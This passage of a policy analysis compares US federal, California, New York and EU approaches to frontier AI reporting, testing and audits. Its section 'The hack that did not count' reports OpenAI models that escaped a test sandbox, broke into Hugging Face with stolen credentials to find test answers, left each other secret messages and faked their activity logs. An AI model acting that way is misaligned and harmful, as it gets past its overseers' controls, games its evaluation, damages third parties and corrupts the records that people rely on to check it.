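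There was little reporting for either review to suspend or waive, because the BIS survey had already ended and the rule had never been binding on companies.

### The fate of the proposed rule

A proposed rule does not lapse when a president revokes the order behind it. The agency can finalise it, withdraw it by publishing a notice, or leave it pending. BIS appears to have published neither a final rule nor a withdrawal notice under the proposal's docket number (BIS-2024-0047) or regulatory identifier (0694-AJ55).

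In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still included the proposal's title in a list of BIS rules. This is weak evidence that BIS meant to finish the rule, since regulatory agendas can include rules that an agency has completed or dropped.

BIS was much more open about a separate export rule on AI chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before that rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it intended to rescind it (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Exporters urgently needed to know whether to comply with the chip rule, but nobody needed to know this about the reporting rule, so BIS could stop work on the reporting rule without an announcement.

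BIS might be able to revive the rule without Biden's order. The text reproduced in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) cites three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, the 2012 order and Biden's order. Deleting the third would leave the other two. The rule also contains its own thresholds and definitions.

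BIS would need to revise its explanation of the rule more than the rule's text. It had presented the rule as a way to carry out an order that is no longer in force, so a court would probably expect a new explanation. BIS would also be wise to ask for new comments, because it gathered the old ones in 2024, before reasoning models changed how developers use computing power, and several of its assumptions about training compute no longer hold.

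### Was there a good reason to drop the reports?

Trump gave his reasons in general terms. In Executive Order 14179, he wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and that existing policies were barriers to innovation. In June 2026, he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers.

The complaint about ideology has little to do with the reporting duty. The closest connection is BIS's definition of red-team testing, which gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of what testers might look for. But the rule did not require anyone to test for discrimination, and the government was mainly interested in weapons, hacking and the security of the models.

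The complaint that reporting held back innovation is only slightly stronger. The reports would have cost very little compared with a single large training run, too little to hold back companies such as OpenAI or Google.

More serious reasons to hesitate about the reporting duty were the danger of a leak, the shaky legal basis for questions about biological weapons, and companies' fear that reports would lead to heavier regulation. Trump did not make these arguments in his orders, and each could have justified narrowing the duty as easily as ending it.

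The arguments for keeping the reports predate the revocation. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule, it argued that the rule would protect against abuses that could undermine global security while fostering innovation. The Future of Life Institute called the rule "a promising first step" in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

The timing of the revocation makes the case for the reporting duty look stronger now. Grok 3, the first model known to have passed the general threshold, came out a month later, so the government ended the duty just as companies began to release the models it was written for. Trump could have kept section 4.2 while revoking the rest of Biden's order, much of which dealt with other subjects.

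### A voluntary review for models that can hack

By the summer of 2026 the White House had become more interested in seeing new models before their release. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. That day, Cameron (2026) described a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. She noted that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier version of the order, written partly in response to Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had called too dangerous to release publicly.

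The two versions differed most in how long officials could have a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Trump settled on 30 days.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". The order does not define these by training compute. Agencies had to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as covered. A developer can then:

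- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

All three steps are voluntary. Officials had until 1 August 2026 to design the framework, but Trump did not require them to publish it or to name the companies taking part.

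The order departs from Biden's approach in two useful ways. A model like GPT-5, which outperformed its predecessor with less training, could fall below a compute threshold and still qualify as a covered model if it were good enough at hacking. Officials also get access to the model itself, so they can run their own tests. Under the 2023 order, they depended on whatever tests the developer had chosen to run.

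The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST already had similar access through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it major models before and after their public release. The new order offers a more formal process and gives the NSA a central role. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the framework "voluntary in form" but thought it built significant institutional machinery.

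The framework also leaves out much of what the old reports covered. It deals only with cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice with a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It does not ask developers about planned training runs or large computing clusters. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs national security officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. That work could include sharing information, but it too depends on cooperation.

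A capability threshold also creates a practical problem, because a company can calculate its own training compute but cannot run classified tests by itself. It has to go to the government to find out whether its model is covered, and a company that would rather not know can choose not to ask.

### The same model under two systems

The earlier example shows how much the two approaches differ. The developer planned a large training run in February and released the model on 1 December. Under the 2024 rule, BIS would have learned of the run about four months before it began, but might not have received the full test results until more than ten weeks after the release.

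Under Trump's order, officials might hear nothing about the model until the developer contacted them in the autumn. If it did, and the 30 days ran up to the public release on 1 December, they could have the model from 1 November. They could spend a month trying to make it break into computer systems, and could tell the developer what they found. If the developer did not contact them, they would learn about the model when it was released.

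Under the order, the 30 days run back from release to trusted partners, which could happen well before public release. The order does not specify what happens if a company has no such partners and releases directly to the public. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered access for only two days would still fit the wording.

The voluntary review probably gives the government more useful information about cyber risks than the old reports did when a careful company trains a model in secret, but it provides nothing when a company does not want to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service raised the same concern about developers that decline to take part, and warned that the criteria might be too narrow or the review too short. It also expected that participants might face probing questions about their training data and red-team results, so officials could end up asking some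 of the questions BIS used to ask, but only of volunteers.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it does not mention mandatory reporting. A president could keep the voluntary review and also order BIS to restart its surveys. The administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model in June 2026.

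### Six companies promise to audit themselves

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for artificial intelligence and does not imply anything about a system's abilities. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes four layers of control that the companies promised to set up:

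- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same things;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

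The Accord calls for much more from companies than the 2023 reporting duty did, including monitoring their models and hiring an auditor, neither of which Biden's order required. But the reports under the Accord go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers, as Arnold & Porter describe them, involves a report to the government. Federal officials might therefore never learn that an auditor had found a failure in a company's controls.

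No agency can enforce the Accord directly. Trump called it morally binding. Arnold & Porter think it could still have legal effects, because a company that breaks a public promise may face claims for deceptive practices, and a listed company that misleads investors may also face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Customers could write the four layers into contracts, and courts could come to treat them as the standard of care, even for companies that never signed.

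These effects are real but slow, and most depend on someone discovering that a company has broken its promise. Outsiders may find that difficult because audit reports go to the board.

In early December, company representatives met federal officials to agree on the next steps. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies committed to creating their internal teams and hiring external auditors by the end of 2026. The White House said it wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess compliance with the Accord. An auditor hired at the end of December would have about a month before that meeting, enough to plan an audit but probably not to complete one.

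The Accord says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It also calls on every company that trains and deploys frontier models to adopt the four layers, which a voluntary agreement among six companies cannot bring about.

### Bills that would bring back disclosure

Several proposals in Congress would require companies to disclose information but not to get permission before releasing a model. They differ mainly in who would receive the information.

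Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs want much of it to be public. Their AI Foundation Model Transparency Act appeared on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). It would tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, to write disclosure rules for foundation models. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* lists what developers would have to reveal, including:

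- summaries of their training data and how they manage it;
- the computing power they used for training;
- the model's purposes and possible unintended consequences;
- the precautions it takes with risky questions, for instance about elections, medicine or biological weapons.

Publishing training compute would answer many questions for which outside researchers now rely on estimates. But the bill covers models that companies are about to sell or have already sold, so it would give little warning of a large training run still being planned. It also exempts fully open-source models. This makes some sense for bias and accuracy, since anyone can inspect such a model, but less sense for weapons risks, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

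A Senate bill, the AI Systems Transparency Act, takes a similar approach. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on 24 September that Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford were introducing it, and that the FTC would enforce it. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, the bill would make companies disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse or dangerous behaviour. Companies would have to update these disclosures when they released a new model or substantially changed an old one. The bill would also cover open-source models.

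Only one of the three bills would create a duty close to Biden's, and that duty would probably serve mainly to give the government confidential warnings. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced that bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce after discovering dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents. Commerce would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. The department would also consult developers and other experts, then decide which models to cover.

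This is a better schedule than BIS's quarterly one, because the deadline is counted from the discovery. It still allows some reports to arrive after a model's release. If the developer in the example found a dangerous capability on 27 November, its report would be due on 4 December, three days after the release. Moran could prevent this by also requiring a report before any release.

Like the 2023 order, his bill would require less of a developer that tests less. But it would at least cover a security breach or accident that a company noticed in its ordinary business, without special testing.

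Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a further proposal in October that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Compute thresholds do not measure such use. A developer whose AI systems do much of its research might improve its next model far faster than its chip purchases suggest, and officials relying on training compute would be slow to notice.

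In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and asked for mandatory independent audits. The organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents where they lost control of unreleased models. The October proposal would therefore be one part of what Americans for Responsible Innovation wants.

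### Prospects after the November elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

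The sponsors of the disclosure bills are in a good position to do so. Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, now chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. The caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties, and plans to help write AI bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Coons and Schatz will be in the Senate majority.

Passing a bill will still take Republican votes. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Britt and Lankford already support one of the bills. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. A disclosure bill with Republican sponsors has a better chance than most AI legislation, but only if Trump would sign it.

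Whether federal rules should override state laws may be harder to settle than disclosure itself. Bloomberg Government reported that companies have asked for a federal transparency standard so that they can follow one set of rules instead of several states' different ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Representative Lori Trahan is reportedly rewriting the broader FRONTIER Act along those lines, so that it would override only weaker state laws. A company that already has to report to California and New York gains much less from a federal bill if those state duties remain.

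## What can reporting achieve without any other duty?

Through a reporting duty, the government can learn who is training the largest models, gain time to prepare, and gather facts for later rules. The duty does much less to make companies behave safely unless the public can read the reports or officials have the power to act on them. The best evidence from AI comes from California, where SB 53 has required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. State officials said the best-known AI accident of the law's first year was not serious enough to require a report.

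### What officials gain from reports

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) set out three goals for reporting: to make people aware of risks, to push developers towards safer practices, and to give policymakers enough information to respond. Several of them worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, which would itself have to report.

At its most basic, reporting gives policymakers a list of who is training which models. Outsiders can't compile this list because they lack compute figures for the leading models of 2026. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed that developers register large models with the federal government. They argued that a government needs basic knowledge of these models before it can decide how to regulate them.

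A registry could keep an entry for a model for as long as people use it, whereas the quarterly reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 could have omitted a model once its training ended. If researchers discovered a new way to misuse a family of models, officials could use the registry to look up who had built them and whom to call.

If models are listed in a registry, somebody has to decide when a fine-tuned model needs its own entry. BIS left a similar question open for training runs. Lawmakers could also make it illegal to sell access to an unregistered model. That would be a step towards licensing, although officials would have to register anyone who filled in the form correctly.

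A list with gaps can also mislead, since officials who find no entry may assume that there is no model.

Reports on planned training also give the government time to act. In the earlier example, BIS would have heard about a large run roughly four months before it began. Kolt and colleagues suggest that national security experts who learn of a new cyber or biological capability could propose further evaluations. Under a pure reporting duty, the developer can refuse. Early notice is therefore most useful when the government can act without the developer's help, for example by warning hospitals and power companies to fix their software.

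Officials who read these reports year after year should get better at telling an alarming result from a routine one. Kolt and colleagues call this ability a new "muscle" for governments and expect it to take significant time and talent to build. They note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models at all.

To build this expertise, agencies must hire people who understand the reports, and they compete for those people with the companies that write them. For example, since working on *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's law by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), one contributor has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and another OpenAI.

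A reporting duty can also change what a company does internally, because it has to gather the information before it can report it. Someone must count the operations, list who holds the model weights and keep the test results. An employee who has to sign a statement about security has a reason to check that it's true. This works only if the company thinks it might get caught lying. Kolt and colleagues recommend penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggest that independent auditors could help detect it.

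The same fear can also lead companies to test less. Kolt and colleagues think that compulsory reporting of test results could discourage developers from racing ahead at the expense of safety, but they warn that it may also deter some from testing rigorously. This deterrent is probably weak for a company that already has a large testing programme and a reputation to protect, and stronger for a newcomer. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from legal liability for what they report. That would reassure a newcomer's lawyers, but it would not help with a company that doesn't want officials to know what its tests found.

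Finally, reports can give later rules a basis in fact, but only if officials can compare the answers and lawmakers can see at least a summary. The 2024 survey failed to provide this basis because the government never published its findings. Even anonymous totals might have identified some of the companies, since so few were involved, but officials could still have described the kinds of tests that companies ran and how often those tests found something worrying.

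### Who gets to read the reports

Reports under the 2023 duty were confidential, so they could not lead customers to avoid a developer with poor security, investors to sell its shares, or journalists to ask its executives about a bad test result. Rival developers could not learn from the reports either. If one developer found that its model had deceived the people testing it, the others would hear about it only if that developer chose to tell them.

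Kolt and colleagues propose a middle ground between secrecy and publication. Only the government would see how a company trained its models. Reports on test results, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but only those that contributed reports of their own. The reports could be anonymized for competitors, although Kolt and colleagues admit that readers might guess the source from the tests described.

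Keeping reports secret has advantages, since a company may be franker with a few officials than with the public, and publishing some test results would help an attacker. But only the officials who read a secret report can use it to put pressure on the company, and the Defense Production Act gave them no power to make a developer fix its model. Public reports let many more people apply pressure. Evidence from environmental law suggests that this can work, though probably less well than its supporters claim.

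### What happened when factories had to publish their pollution

The best-studied example is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of industrial pollution in the United States. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories with at least ten full-time employees must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year if they handle more than a set amount, which is 25,000 pounds for most chemicals they make or process.

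The design is much like that of the AI reports. In both, companies take their own measurements, a numerical threshold determines who is covered, and the reporting duty does not limit what anyone may do. The main difference is that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the results for each factory.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the agency first released the figures. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

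Reported releases fell by almost half in about a decade. The decline can't all be attributed to the inventory, because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and the agency ran a voluntary programme to reduce some of the same chemicals.

Some of the reported fall may also not have been real. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, examined factories in Massachusetts and estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline could have come from factories dropping below the reporting thresholds. A factory that drops just below the threshold reports nothing, so its pollution disappears from the total even though most of it continues. If the same were true nationally, the real fall behind a reported 45 per cent could be as small as 27 per cent.

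*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared what factories reported with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, the monitors did not show the large reductions the factories claimed.

This is still decent evidence that publication can change what companies do. Investors and newspapers had known little about these releases, and some of the companies hurt most by the news cleaned up afterwards. But the pressure came from people outside the government, so we can learn very little from this evidence about a confidential scheme like Biden's. Reductions that exist only on paper could also happen in AI. A developer that keeps a model just below 10^26 operations disappears from the reports in the same way, and officials have no equivalent of an air monitor to detect this.

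Even a public AI report might have a weaker effect than the inventory. Anyone can see that 50,000 pounds of a chemical is worse than 10,000, but a model's score on a biology test means little to an investor, and another company may have used a different test.

### Reports that nobody can use

The best-known critics of mandated disclosure are the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that it usually fails. Their examples include loan documents, medical consent forms and the terms that people accept before using software. For disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must provide it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people give up before completing their part, often because they reasonably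 choose to spend their time on other things.

Much of this does not apply to the AI reports. BIS expected to hear from at most 15 companies, and reading their answers would have been someone's job. A specialist is much better able to make use of a 50-page report on one model than a patient is to make use of a consent form.

Their explanation of why lawmakers like disclosure is harder to dismiss. Disclosure costs the government little, offends few people and looks like action, so lawmakers adopt it when they can't agree on anything stronger. Officials may then come to treat collecting the reports as an achievement in itself.

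In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compare disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and ask whether regulators could carry out each of them. A report is useful only if an agency can read it, check it and act on it, so disclosure and registration are harder for regulators than they look, even though companies do most of the work. Officials have few technical means of verifying a developer's claims from documents alone.

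Licensing and auditing need even more expertise, because somebody has to judge whether a model is acceptable before experts have agreed how to measure that. Cuéllar, who had helped to propose the national registry a year earlier, co-wrote the paper. Someone can consistently support a registry while doubting an agency's ability to use it, but anyone who wants the registry should also want to pay for the staff.

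### What California requires

California has tried a more public version of the reporting duty, based on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its principles as "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, so that lawmakers can write better rules later.

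The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as Biden's order. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and uses outside evaluators, and then comply with it;
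- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it.

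If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must also report incidents and publish a shorter report with each model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

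The drafters fixed some of the problems in the federal rule. They count the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't split one model into two runs to stay below the threshold. They require companies to keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years. They also protect employees who work on these risks if those employees report a substantial danger to the attorney general.

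SB 53 doesn't require companies to notify the state of planned training. Their published reports don't have to include training compute either, so outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complained that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A one-line declaration from each company listing its covered models would have removed much of that doubt.

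SB 53 also goes beyond reporting, because it requires a company to keep the promises in its framework. A company that promises to run a test and then skips it has broken the law. But the company chooses what to promise and how much, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 1.4 per cent of the estimated cost of renting chips for one training run at the threshold. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

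### OpenAI and the wording of its promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation within six weeks, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

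OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a high-risk model that could also work by itself for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

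Publication worked well here, up to a point, because it let a small outside group compare OpenAI's promises with its account of the new model and raise a serious question within days. Under the federal scheme, the group would have had no reports to read, and OpenAI would have had no legal duty to follow its own framework.

Any further action depended on the state. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. If ambiguity is a good legal defence, other companies have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks. California could discourage this by setting a minimum level of detail, and Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail to require among the choices the state still has to make.

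Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law required companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That is a little unfair, because having to be honest about a safety plan is a real constraint if outsiders can read the plan and somebody checks what the company says about it.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this weakness. It pointed out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026, after the law had taken effect, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

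### The hack that did not count

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, revealed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said the attacker was a group of its own models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated network, but they found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test.

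On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. It still seems like the sort of event a government would want to hear about.

Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on harm that has already happened. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the best model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to death or injury. Under the 2023 order, companies at least had to report how they protected the weights.

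One part of the definition does not require any harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to rule out the Hugging Face attack, since the models were being evaluated.

That reading seems too broad. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. Later in August, after Snow had given his answer, outside investigators reported that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. It is debatable whether this showed a materially greater risk of mass deaths or billion-dollar damage, but there was a reasonable case for a report.

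When a company isn't sure whether an embarrassing event qualifies under SB 53, it can therefore report the event, or decide that it doesn't qualify and wait to see whether anyone objects. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one. However, the state has to review only the reports that come from developers, and can choose whether to review those from the public.

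Lawmakers deliberately kept the definition narrow. According to the Assembly analysis, they had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. Supporters consider this restraint a strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experimentation and lets the state build rules around demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

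These are good arguments for choosing reporting over detailed technical rules, but they don't justify requiring so little reporting. A state that wants to regulate only demonstrated risks needs reports of the incidents that demonstrate them. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, because regulators can learn from them without anyone being harmed. OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill but now also wants SB 53 strengthened.

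The public learned about the attack from the two companies involved. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Investigators from the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a detailed account, but only because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had been adequate. Bonta has since announced an investigation, and Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A broader reporting duty would have given California an account of the attack within 15 days.

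### Did the reports lead to better rules?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's plan as starting with transparency and building the evidence needed for future regulation. The state soon began considering stronger rules. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 November the state published recommendations that included safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

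It is much less clear that SB 53's reports contributed to this. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027. Officials may have learned something from the confidential risk summaries they receive, but the law had not required anyone to report the attack that dominated the debate. So far, the attack has probably done more than the reporting system to change policy in California.

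One year is too short to judge whether reporting works. Lawmakers can compare what companies promised in their published frameworks with what they did. Every year, starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the law covers, which gives it a chance to recommend a fix for the problem Bauer-Kahan raised.

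### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, its sponsors brought it much closer to SB 53. Both laws focus on large developers and published safety frameworks. They differ mainly in how fast companies must report and who will read the reports.

| | BIS's proposed rule | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
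| Advance notice of training runs | Yes, every quarter | No | No |
| Safety frameworks | Not required | Public | Public |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Agency that receives reports | BIS | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

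The shorter deadline will help in an emergency, when two weeks is a long time, but it makes no difference to events that fall outside the definition of an incident.

The new office matters more, because it gives New York a permanent body whose main job is to oversee these companies. It must publish an annual report. Large developers must register with the office and share its running costs, and registration is due to begin in November 2026. These requirements deal with two of the problems that Guha and colleagues identified, since the office should know which companies it is responsible for and have money to hire people who can read their reports. Checking the reports will still be difficult because New York's law, unlike the one Illinois passed later, does not require an independent audit.

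According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose more about AI systems that help build their successors. To avoid California's problem, the bill should require companies to report near misses and the theft of model weights, even when no one has been hurt.

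## What would mandatory testing and audits add?

A duty to test would give the government results for every covered model, including those whose developers would not otherwise have tested them. A duty to hire auditors would give officials some reason to believe what companies report. Neither duty would necessarily stop a dangerous release.

A test measures what a model can do, or what it tends to do when nobody steers it. An audit checks whether a company did what the law or its own policy requires, which an auditor can do without running the model. The most recent American laws and bills rely mainly on audits.

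Under the 2023 order and the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024, officials would have lacked:

- results from any developer that had chosen not to test;
- common methods, without which nobody can compare one company's score with another's;
- confirmation from anyone outside the company;
- results before a model's release (in the earlier example, the full results could have arrived 75 days after it).

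A law can supply one of these and leave out the rest. No scheme discussed here guarantees all four.

### Who has to run the tests?

The European Union's AI Act requires testing as well as a notification much like Biden's. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. It must then evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (also called red-team testing), reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer in the earlier example, which planned its training run in February, would have had to notify the Commission by mid-March at the latest, a month before its first notification to BIS.

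The developer still does its own testing under the EU AI Act, but the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself if those are not enough. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's testing duties apply to any company that offers a covered model there, so the leading American developers already have to test most of their models. An American testing law would add more for models that companies use only internally. It would also give American officials a right to results that they can now see only if a company agrees.

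In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". Examples included a biological attack with mass casualties and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

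SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let developers choose their own tests but required them to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. This handled the lack of common methods well, because an auditor who can rerun a test can also see whether it was too easy. Within 30 days of release, the developer would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement with the outcome of its assessment. For a model released on 1 December, the statement would have been due on 31 December, about six weeks before the full results were due under BIS's rule.

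Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the government to do the testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme of standardised, classified tests. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. One part of a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office has the same headings as the Hawley programme, so the idea may have wider support.

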